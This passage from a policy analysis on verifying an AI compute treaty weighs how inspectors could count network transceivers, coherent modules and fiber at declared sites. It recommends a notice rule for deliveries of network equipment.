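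| What inspectors count | What it would show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Switches and transceivers at a declared site | Whether the chips have a training network | The number needed depends heavily on the design |
| Coherent modules at the site's outside connections | How much data the site can exchange with others | A few dozen modules are enough for a fast link |
| Fiber routes and spare fibers | Which sites a state could link quickly | Capacity depends on the equipment at the ends |
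| National stocks and production of transceivers | How quickly a state could wire more chips | Civilian networks use far more than one cluster needs |

The first count would be the most useful. A site with 100,000 chips and 5,000 transceivers is unlikely to be ready for a large run, because even a minimal network needs about ten times as many transceivers. However, the number of transceivers per chip can mislead because it varies with network design. Huawei's CloudMatrix pods use 18 per chip, while switches with co-packaged optics need no separate transceiver modules. Inspectors would therefore need a diagram of the connections as well as a total.

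The equipment that links sites is too small and common for a national count to reveal much. The 11 Tbit/s link in the example needs only 56 coherent modules and one pair of fibers. It would make more sense to inspect the cables where they enter a declared site and record the capacity of the attached equipment. Even then, a state with fast civilian lines nearby could add capacity within weeks.

Tracking every transceiver in the world would be a huge task for little benefit. Even the largest conventional network for 100,000 chips would use only 1.4 percent of the fast data center modules shipped in 2025. A rough estimate of a country's stocks and factory output would still help other governments judge how long rewiring would take.

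Changes in the count could also give early warning. A state can install links while it still honors the cap, but it would have to explain why a site had added 100,000 transceivers and no chips. The draft's schedule is too slow for this, because countries would update their registers only every 90 days, and a state could light dark fiber in one to three months. The draft requires 14 days' notice before anyone moves AI chips. A similar requirement for large deliveries of network equipment to declared sites would give inspectors time to ask questions before workers installed it.
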